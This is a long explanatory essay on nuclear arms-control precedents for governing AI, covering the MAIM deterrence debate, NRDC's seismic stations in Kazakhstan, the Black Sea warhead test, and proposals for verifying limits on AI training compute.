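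Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, modelled the proposal on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the UN in December 1953. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group that most other states could join. Members would hold frontier AI developers to common safety standards and share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the riskiest models from states outside the group. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the restrictions would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A central body would set standards, and its experts and other members would check whether each state met them. A state that broke the rules could lose its access to chips.

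O'Keefe acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. Chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. A state might accept shared chips or models and then leave the agreement. The plan works best if private companies develop the most advanced AI, because governments may be unwilling to regulate their own military projects. China was also trying to build a chip industry that did not depend on the United States or its allies.

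The comparison between chips and fissile material works better for limiting the training of models than for preventing their spread. Each new bomb needs more fissile material, so controlling the material limits the size of an arsenal. Training a frontier model takes many chips, but afterwards anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them at almost no cost. Running the copies on a large scale still takes chips, so controls on chips would still have some effect. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

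Some proposals rely on chips for much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, until someone can develop it safely. Governments would locate and monitor existing AI chips.

Input control has the clearest parallel in official policy. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration published a rule that sorted the world's countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. The rule was due to take effect that May, but a week earlier President Trump's administration signalled that it would repeal it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The rule resembled O'Keefe's restrictions more than the promise to share benefits. It is weak evidence of the essay's influence,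 because the United States had already started restricting exports of AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined an American-led framework on AI, which Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents as a diplomatic breakthrough. The framework also resembles O'Keefe's group of states in some ways, but that does not show that the idea came from the essay.

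### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) drew on nuclear deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Either risk would give rivals reason to stop a state from building superintelligence.

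*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival governments would also have the means to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to defend. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Since each government can expect its rivals to sabotage such a bid, none should attempt one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

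*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of escalation. A state would begin by spying on AI developers and could then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs. After that it could openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons, bomb them, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, governments would explain the ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. The paper also suggests that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences.

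Some of the strongest criticism came from RAND, where much of the theory of stability began. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could lead to war.

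AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress is harder to observe than the three authors admit. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a government may not know who sabotaged its project or how a rival would retaliate.

A simplified example shows why detection matters. Suppose that 1 in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of these but also raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about two out of three attacks would hit a harmless one. Inspections would lower the error rate, but governments would have to agree to them first.

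Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to strike second, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay exposed to attack, as cities were under the ABM Treaty, while Mazarr wants to disperse, harden and defend them, like missiles.

This reflects a disagreement about how superintelligence would arrive. If it came suddenly and gave one country a decisive lead, rivals might feel they had to act at once. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Under his approach, the United States and China would instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other's progress, avoid falling far behind and prepare their societies for accidents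 and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This fairly answers critics who treat sabotage as something MAIM would introduce, but it does not address the problem of detection, since spies could make the same mistakes whether or not governments adopted a doctrine.

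The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a different objection, that states will race anyway because only the winner would gain supremacy, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. That conclusion follows only if a state can expect to finish before its rivals stop it, which Hendrycks and colleagues deny.

The CAIS Action Fund has published a statement urging policymakers to implement the strategy. Researchers at a US government laboratory have also written about MAIM, though in their own names and not the laboratory's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. Official adoption would be hard to recognise from outside, because governments keep sabotage plans secret and were sabotaging one another's weapons programmes long before MAIM was proposed in 2025.

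### The case against the comparison

Nuclear weapons have one main use, while AI is a general-purpose technology that businesses, hospitals and schools want. Strict limits on AI would therefore sacrifice far more benefits than limits on bombs. Private companies lead AI development, and tens of firms and countries take part. People can copy a model but not a warhead, and experts dispute how dangerous AI is. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* concluded in 2024 that the differences matter more than the similarities. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at a meeting with two members of Congress often compared the two technologies but stressed that AI needs new approaches to managing risk.

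Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without much loss. They see no obvious point at which improvements in AI would similarly stop adding much. If each improvement brings further military and economic advantages, a government has less reason to stop at any agreed level.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but replies that critics have misunderstood the comparison's purpose. Hatz argues that it is useful to show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and that researchers can borrow nuclear vocabulary even if the two technologies are not alike. This is a good defence of much of the research, but a weaker one of proposals that rely on a similarity, such as O'Keefe's, which treats chips as a bottleneck like enriched uranium. Familiarity can also make a precedent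 seem more relevant than it is. Fujimoto and Benz chose the nuclear case partly because it offers the longest record of verified agreements between hostile superpowers, but also because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence.

The dispute over MAIM gives some support to Hatz's claim about vocabulary. Hendrycks and Mazarr both invoke mutual assured destruction but reach opposite conclusions about whether to protect data centres. Because they use the same terms, it is easy to tell that they disagree about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and whether a rival could see it coming.

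## How technical research makes agreements verifiable

The argument over MAIM was partly about whether a government can tell how far a rival's AI project has progressed. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear tests. Every US president from Eisenhower to Carter sought a complete ban on testing, and the main American objection was that the Soviet Union would keep testing secretly underground. Experiments could show whether secret tests would be detected, though not whether Soviet leaders wanted to cheat.

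The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, assumes that each country would cheat if it were confident of escaping detection. Researchers can then set intentions aside and study how small an explosion their instruments can detect, whether they can distinguish it from an earthquake, how accurately they can measure its size, and how a country could evade detection. Politicians still have to decide how much undetected cheating their country could tolerate.

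### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The best-known private attempt to answer these questions came from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In the summer of 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda and said nobody could verify it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, thought private scientists could place seismometers, which record ground movement, around the American test site in Nevada. In *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*, Cochran (2026) recalls realising that nobody would fund this because it would seem to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested placing seismometers around test sites in both countries.

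In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but the attempt ended when a Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted on adding a call for the United States to join the moratorium. The Federation of American Scientists then invited Cochran to a meeting with Soviet researchers, where he discussed the idea with the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. Von Hippel was about to see Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev. Velikhov had already proposed a nongovernmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, an idea similar to the unmanned seismic stations scientists suggested in 1962. He agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow that May. On 28 May NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement there to set up three stations near each country's main test site.

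NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited a field team, mainly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. The team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, where it learned that it had no permission to travel to the test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Cochran and a member of the Academy drafted a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and the authorities allowed the trip. The first station opened on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 km from the test site.

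The participants disagree about how official the project was. Cochran says Velikhov never obtained all the permissions he needed. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), Velikhov says he already had permission after talking to Gorbachev and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the armed forces. The Soviet leadership saw the project's political value, since the party instructed its propaganda department to publicise the joint work. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*) that he suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments were worth doing anyway.

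The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada, but not Soviet tests. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, an officer flew to each station before every test and sealed the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off for about half of the next two months. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) argued that this did little harm, because the project's purpose was to show that a network could detect unannounced tests.

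In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were. A station 255 km away clearly recorded an explosion of about 10 tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) reports magnitudes of about 3.1 for two charges of 9 tons. A 20-ton charge produced only 2.7, because it blew out of the ground and less of its energy went into the rock.

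### From magnitude to kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists estimate the yield of a test from the size of the waves it sends through the Earth, using the formula

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. They find *a* and *b* by plotting the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know. A tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by *b*, and *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site. To get from a magnitude to a yield, they turn the formula round: *Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*).

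Khalturin and colleagues give calibrations for the two main test sites, for explosions in hard rock below the water table.

| Test site | Formula | Yield at magnitude 6.1 | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | about 160 kilotons | 6.08 |
| Nevada | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 490 kilotons | 5.68 |

The same seismic signal could therefore mean a test close to the limit or one more than three times over it, depending on the geology of the site. The rock deep under the Nevada site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. The first formulas came from American and French tests, and American analysts calibrated them for Nevada. Without a correction, the formulas made Soviet tests look far too large.

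This difference had caused disagreement before the treaty existed. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground and told negotiators that the seismic signal matched that of a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe the claim without more details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet statement understandable now that seismologists know how much the two sites differ.

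### The charge that Moscow broke the limit

American intelligence analysts began to suspect violations soon after the two countries signed the treaty. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". By then the government was already correcting for geology, but outside seismologists thought the correction was too small. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the claims of cheating on a failure to account for the differences between the test sites.

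A rough calculation shows how much the size of the correction matters. At 150 kilotons, the two formulas differ by 0.4 magnitude units. An analyst who subtracts the full 0.4 from a Soviet reading of 6.1 and uses the Nevada formula gets a yield of about 158 kilotons. Subtracting only 0.2 gives about 280 kilotons, which looks like a clear violation.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues against the correction, accusing the Carter administration of introducing it in 1977 to avoid a confrontation by making tests of around 300 kilotons appear to comply. It adds that within a year, Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. Choosing a correction because it makes the other side look honest would be circular, so the correction needed support from evidence that did not assume Soviet compliance.

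Surface waves provided some of the evidence, because they travel along the outside of the Earth and do not pass through the hot rock deep under Nevada as other seismic waves do. Yields calculated from them put the seven largest Soviet tests at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1982 close to 150 kilotons. NRDC's stations in Kazakhstan offered another check. A seismic wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. Recording American tests from Kazakhstan could therefore help measure the geological difference between the two sites, even if the stations never recorded a Soviet test. Cochran reported in 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Other seismologists had already made most of the case for correcting yield estimates to account for geology, so the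 stations mainly confirmed the correction.

Random error also made compliant tests look suspicious. Analysts often gave their estimates an uncertainty of a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons meant the true yield was probably between 75 and 300. If a country repeatedly tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of its tests will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, they found about as many. The treaty's drafters had expected small mistakes, and van der Vink and Paine describe a "whoops" clause that allowed for one or two slight breaches a year.

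The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) told a Senate committee that newer evidence supported this conclusion, including a Soviet test whose yield American scientists had measured at the test site. Much of that evidence remained classified, so outside researchers could not check it.

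### How much a cheat could hide

A test ban is harder to verify than a 150-kiloton limit, because a country that cheated would try to hide small explosions. The most effective way to hide one is to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times weaker. The high-frequency signal becomes only seven to ten times weaker. This is one reason seismologists wanted the high-frequency data that NRDC was collecting.

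The Office of Technology Assessment thought stations outside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Between about 2 and 10 kilotons, monitoring would also require stations inside the country and rules on large industrial explosions. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that existing methods could identify a muffled test. Jack Evernden, Archambeau and a colleague were more optimistic and calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them on Soviet territory, could verify a one-kiloton limit. NRDC's early recordings agreed with their assumptions, but the recordings came from only one small part of the Soviet Union.

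Mining blasts later proved less of a problem than many had feared. Industrial countries set off several hundred blasts larger than a kiloton each year, and the Semipalatinsk formula would predict hundreds of events above magnitude 4.5. Khalturin and colleagues found that seismologists could detect about a hundredth as many blasts as such predictions implied. Miners usually fire charges in a rapid sequence, which produces a much weaker signal than one explosion of the same total size.

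NRDC set out to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. Its stations showed that a superpower would accept foreign instruments near its test site and that the instruments worked well there, but not that a network could detect every test of military value.

### From a private project to a treaty

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC claimed that its project had led to the vote by persuading moderate members that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine describes the result as a complete surprise even to supporters of a test ban, and also mentions the agreement with the Academy. Paine helped to design the measure as a congressional aide and later worked for NRDC, so both accounts come from interested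 parties. The timing is consistent with NRDC's claim, but Gorbachev had stopped testing a year earlier, and that alone might have won some votes. Congress dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland.

The administration preferred a different inspection method, called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. For large tests this was accurate to a factor of about 1.3, but it required foreign staff at every test and could not detect secret tests. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit NRDC's sites around the Nevada Test Site only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration, and the Soviet side refused.

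Cochran accused officials of using CORRTEX to delay a test ban, and he had some evidence. Frank Gaffney, who had worked on arms control at the Pentagon under Reagan, wrote in 1988 that time spent measuring yields would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a complete ban. Opponents of an agreement can therefore support verification research, as long as it answers a question that matters little to them.

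The two governments tried both methods in 1988, when each measured a test at the other's site. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the governments signed new rules for verifying the 1974 treaty in June 1990, and the rules allowed both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the 1988 experiment with making ratification possible in December 1990.

NRDC's most direct contribution to official policy was probably two seismic stations in the Soviet Union, at Arti and Obninsk. They began under NRDC's second agreement with the Academy, in 1987, and the US government had taken over their funding by the time the new rules named them and a third Soviet station for American use. But the treaty limited only large tests, and a complete ban was not ready for signature until 1996.

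The Soviet system may have helped the scientists, because one who convinced Gorbachev could change national policy. *The paradox of state strength* (2009) argues that foreign and Soviet supporters of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to promote their ideas but less effective.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

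Cochran and Velikhov next chose a harder problem. The Soviet Union wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships, but critics said no one could verify them. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile on board.

The NRDC team placed its detector on the launch tube, about 70 cm from the warhead. The Soviet authorities allowed ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls adding "setup and calibration" periods, which brought the total to about 24 minutes. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 and estimated that the detector would have worked from up to 4 metres away. A Soviet team detected the warhead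 from about 70 metres with a neutron detector on a helicopter, which Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) describe in a paper also called *The Black Sea Experiment*. Two other Soviet instruments did not detect the warhead.

The experiment could not show that a ship had no nuclear weapons. The missile was above deck in an unshielded tube, so it was unusually easy to find. A navy could shield its warheads, keep them near a reactor or store them on shore until a crisis. Cochran has since said he knew beforehand that radiation detectors could not verify a ban, but wanted a chance to take the measurements.

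The American team thought that short radiation measurements would not reveal the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had worked out the general type of warhead by comparing the data with American designs. Radiation measurements are more useful when inspectors have a narrower question. Under the INF Treaty, as Fujimoto and Benz recount, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside.

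After the experiment, Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, proposing that both navies store these weapons on land. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each ordered most of them ashore without verification. The technical problem had not changed, but the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted the weapons off their ships.

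### Measuring computation

Seismometers and radiation detectors measure physical effects that experts from rival countries can check for themselves. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and agree on what harm it might do. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore rely on measuring the computation that goes into a model, much as seismologists measured an explosion without seeing the bomb.

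Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out the most influential proposal for verifying limits on AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Governments would register advanced chips as they left the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect thousands of them. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Developers would record every large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages.

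Inspectors would then visit data centres, pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer would have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. To check that the developer's record was genuine, the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results. If they matched, the inspectors could work out how much computation the whole run had used and whether it broke any rules.

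Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A run at the limit would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip.
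- 100 days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If the developer waited a year, about 7,900 would be enough. Newer chips would reduce both numbers.

Random sampling keeps the inspectors' work manageable. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, a randomly chosen chip has a 2.9 per cent chance of having been used. A sample of 100 chips would miss the run only about 5 per cent of the time. To catch a run a tenth as large with the same confidence, inspectors would need to sample about 1,000. These figures hold only if the register is complete and the fingerprints are genuine.

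In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying agreements on AI could become about as difficult as the nuclear verification that governments had already managed. Researchers would need to find ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to set up a partial verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted an agreement. The seismic stations likewise existed before there was a treaty to verify.

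Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to verifying AI training than it was to monitoring nuclear tests with seismology. A training record contains a company's most valuable methods, and perhaps those of a military programme, whereas an explosion reveals little about the design of a bomb. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries needed more trust to share more complex technologies. Checking a rival's training record by repeating parts of the run would require either a great deal of trust or a computer that could do the check and reveal only the result.

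In a 2025 study for RAND, Baker and colleagues described six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through interviews and whistleblower protection. If one method failed, the others might still catch a violation. A 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative found that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, although some would require large investments in monitoring equipment for data centres.

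### What exists so far

Researchers and companies have built parts of this system, at very different levels of readiness.

| Method | What it would check | What exists | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips each country has, and who holds them | Sales records and export licences, but no international register | Smuggling or undeclared factories |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether chips are where their owners say they are | Methods that could be adapted from nuclear inspections | Hidden sites |
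| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is and what it has been running | Software that confirms a chip's identity or location | Tampering by the owner |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a developer's records are true | Experiments on small models | False records that fall within the margin of error |

Checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. If a chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds to answer a signal from a computer at a known location, it must be within 1,500 km of that computer, because no signal could make the round trip faster. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Such software could help find smuggled chips, but it does not show what the chips are doing.

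Some Nvidia chips can prove to a distant user that they are genuine and running approved software. This protection was meant mainly for customers who rent computers from someone else, but in an arms control agreement the party being inspected would own the computers and could take them apart. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could defeat similar protections in server processors and, through them, those on Nvidia's chips.

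In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to check training records. Their methods caught a wide range of forgeries, but the tests used language models much smaller than the most advanced ones. Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives a slightly different result, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and a developer could try to pass off cheating as one of them. Seismologists had a similar problem when they estimated the yields of nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit.

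NRDC installed monitoring equipment in a rival country in 1986, but no institute is publicly known to have done the same in a rival's AI data centres. A trial could use a small model with no commercial value, so that neither side would risk its secrets. It would test whether inspectors could do their work and whether the hosts would let them, which laboratory research cannot show.

### Efficient algorithms, scattered chips and secret sites

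A limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the 10^26-operation model in the example in 100 days with about 3,600 chips after two years, and about 450 after four. Nuclear weapons designers also improved their methods, but this did not change the size of the explosion that a 150-kiloton limit allowed.

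Governments could lower the limit as training methods improved, but they would have to monitor many more computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training above 10^24 operations, which about 290 of these chips could reach in 100 days. It also proposes restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would find those restrictions even harder to verify, since a few people can do such research with a small number of chips.

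Developers might also spread a training run over many sites. Chips training the same model normally exchange data constantly, so companies usually put them in one place. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that eight groups of machines could train a small language model just as well while exchanging 500 times less data. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in several countries. That run used roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the amount in the example, so it does not show that the method would work for frontier models. Still, inspectors could not safely assume that every large run needs a large building.

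A single site with 29,000 H100 chips would use about 40 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, and analysts might spot it in satellite images. If the chips were divided among 29 sites, each site would use about 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. A complete register would still show that the chips were missing. However, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China the year before, with a wide margin of error. A register with a gap that large at the start could miss several runs of 29,000 chips each. China also makes its own AI chips, and to count those, outsiders would have to rely on Chinese declarations or inspect the factories.

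Baker and colleagues put great weight on human sources. A large secret AI project would need engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Nuclear inspectors have depended on such sources too. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

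## How institutes count weapons and computing power from outside

Research institutes usually count weapons from documents and photographs that anyone could obtain, unlike the exiles who revealed the plant at Natanz, who relied on people with inside knowledge. NRDC, the group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, published five *Nuclear Weapons Databooks* between 1984 and 1994, with figures and technical details for the American arsenal and others. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published such estimates in its Nuclear Notebook column since 1987. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists now writes the column with colleagues, and SIPRI prints a yearly count in its Yearbook. Researchers have recently begun to count AI data centres in much the same way.

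### Building an estimate

Analysts usually have to piece an estimate together from fragments. In *The Sixth Branch* (2009), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes how NRDC located American tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in Germany in the 1990s. Its analysts knew which category of officer looked after the weapons, so they searched the phone books of all the US bases in the country for people with that job and mapped the results.

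In a 2021 account of its methods, SIPRI lists budgets, treaty declarations, declassified intelligence, press reports, leaks, private talks with officials and satellite images as sources, and explains how they can mislead. A military agency may exaggerate a rival's arsenal to win a larger budget. In 2018 the US government said that Russia had up to 2,000 tactical warheads, but in 2021 its Defense Intelligence Agency gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000. News outlets copy one another's mistakes, and think tanks sometimes repeat them. Some reported that a Chinese submarine carried 16 new missiles when it carried 12 older ones.

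A country's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limits how many warheads it could have made. Dividing the stock by the amount needed for one bomb overestimates the arsenal, because governments keep some material in reserve. For Israel, this method produces estimates of 200 to 400 warheads. SIPRI put the number below 100, after also considering leaked intelligence and Israel's forces for delivering the weapons.

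*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a web page the Federation keeps up to date, gives these estimates for the start of 2026.

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Past treaty data, observed forces, US statements |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Declassified totals up to September 2023 |
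| China | 620 | 620 | Satellite images, US statements |
| France | 290 | 370 | Official figures, which stopped in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Official figures, which stopped in 2021 |
| India | 190 | 190 | Observed forces, estimates of nuclear material |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Observed forces, estimates of nuclear material |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Estimates of nuclear material, observed forces, US intelligence |
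| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Estimates of nuclear material, nuclear tests |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

The figures look more exact than they are. The Russian stockpile of 4,400 is the sum of 1,796 deployed warheads, 810 long-range warheads in storage and 1,794 tactical warheads. The analysts warn of significant uncertainty but give no margin of error for the total. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Yearbook, gives the same world total, but the same two people lead both counts, so the match does not independently confirm the figure.

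Some of the evidence is also private, so readers cannot check it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads, partly because US officials told them privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry some. SIPRI, however, has described its nuclear data as based exclusively on public material.

Governments occasionally release figures that analysts can check their estimates against. In May 2021, the Federation estimated the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads (Isaacs, 2021, *Updated global nuclear weapons count*). Later that year, the Biden administration announced that the total had been 3,750 in September 2020, little more than 1 per cent higher. But this was an easy test, because the government had published a total of 3,822 for 2017 and the analysts only had to project it forward. China has never published a total. For Russia, the best available check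 is another estimate. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, some 200 more than Kristensen and Korda think likely.

Nuclear arsenals are becoming harder to count from outside. Britain stopped publishing figures for its stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data under New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

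### Auditing the government

Gusterson argues that NRDC, the Federation and the Union of Concerned Scientists audit nuclear policy, meaning that they check whether officials are acting on sound information, as congressional oversight, press reporting and reviews of intelligence also do. Physicists at the Union, for example, accused the US government of rigging missile defence tests and exaggerating what the system could do. Gusterson calls such groups a "sixth branch" of American checks and balances, after the three branches of government, the press, and scientific advisers, whom the scholar Sheila Jasanoff had called the fifth.

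Unlike a company's auditors, who have a right to see its accounts and are supposed to have no stake in the result, these groups could not see classified files and campaigned for smaller arsenals. Gusterson recognises that they are partly advocates, but he thinks their figures earned respect even among people who built the weapons. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory told him that they often used NRDC's numbers in public talks because they were not allowed to use classified ones. He takes this as an implicit admission that the numbers were accurate. It is some evidence of accuracy, since experts would probably avoid figures they knew to be badly wrong, but the scientists needed public numbers and NRDC's may have been the only ones available.

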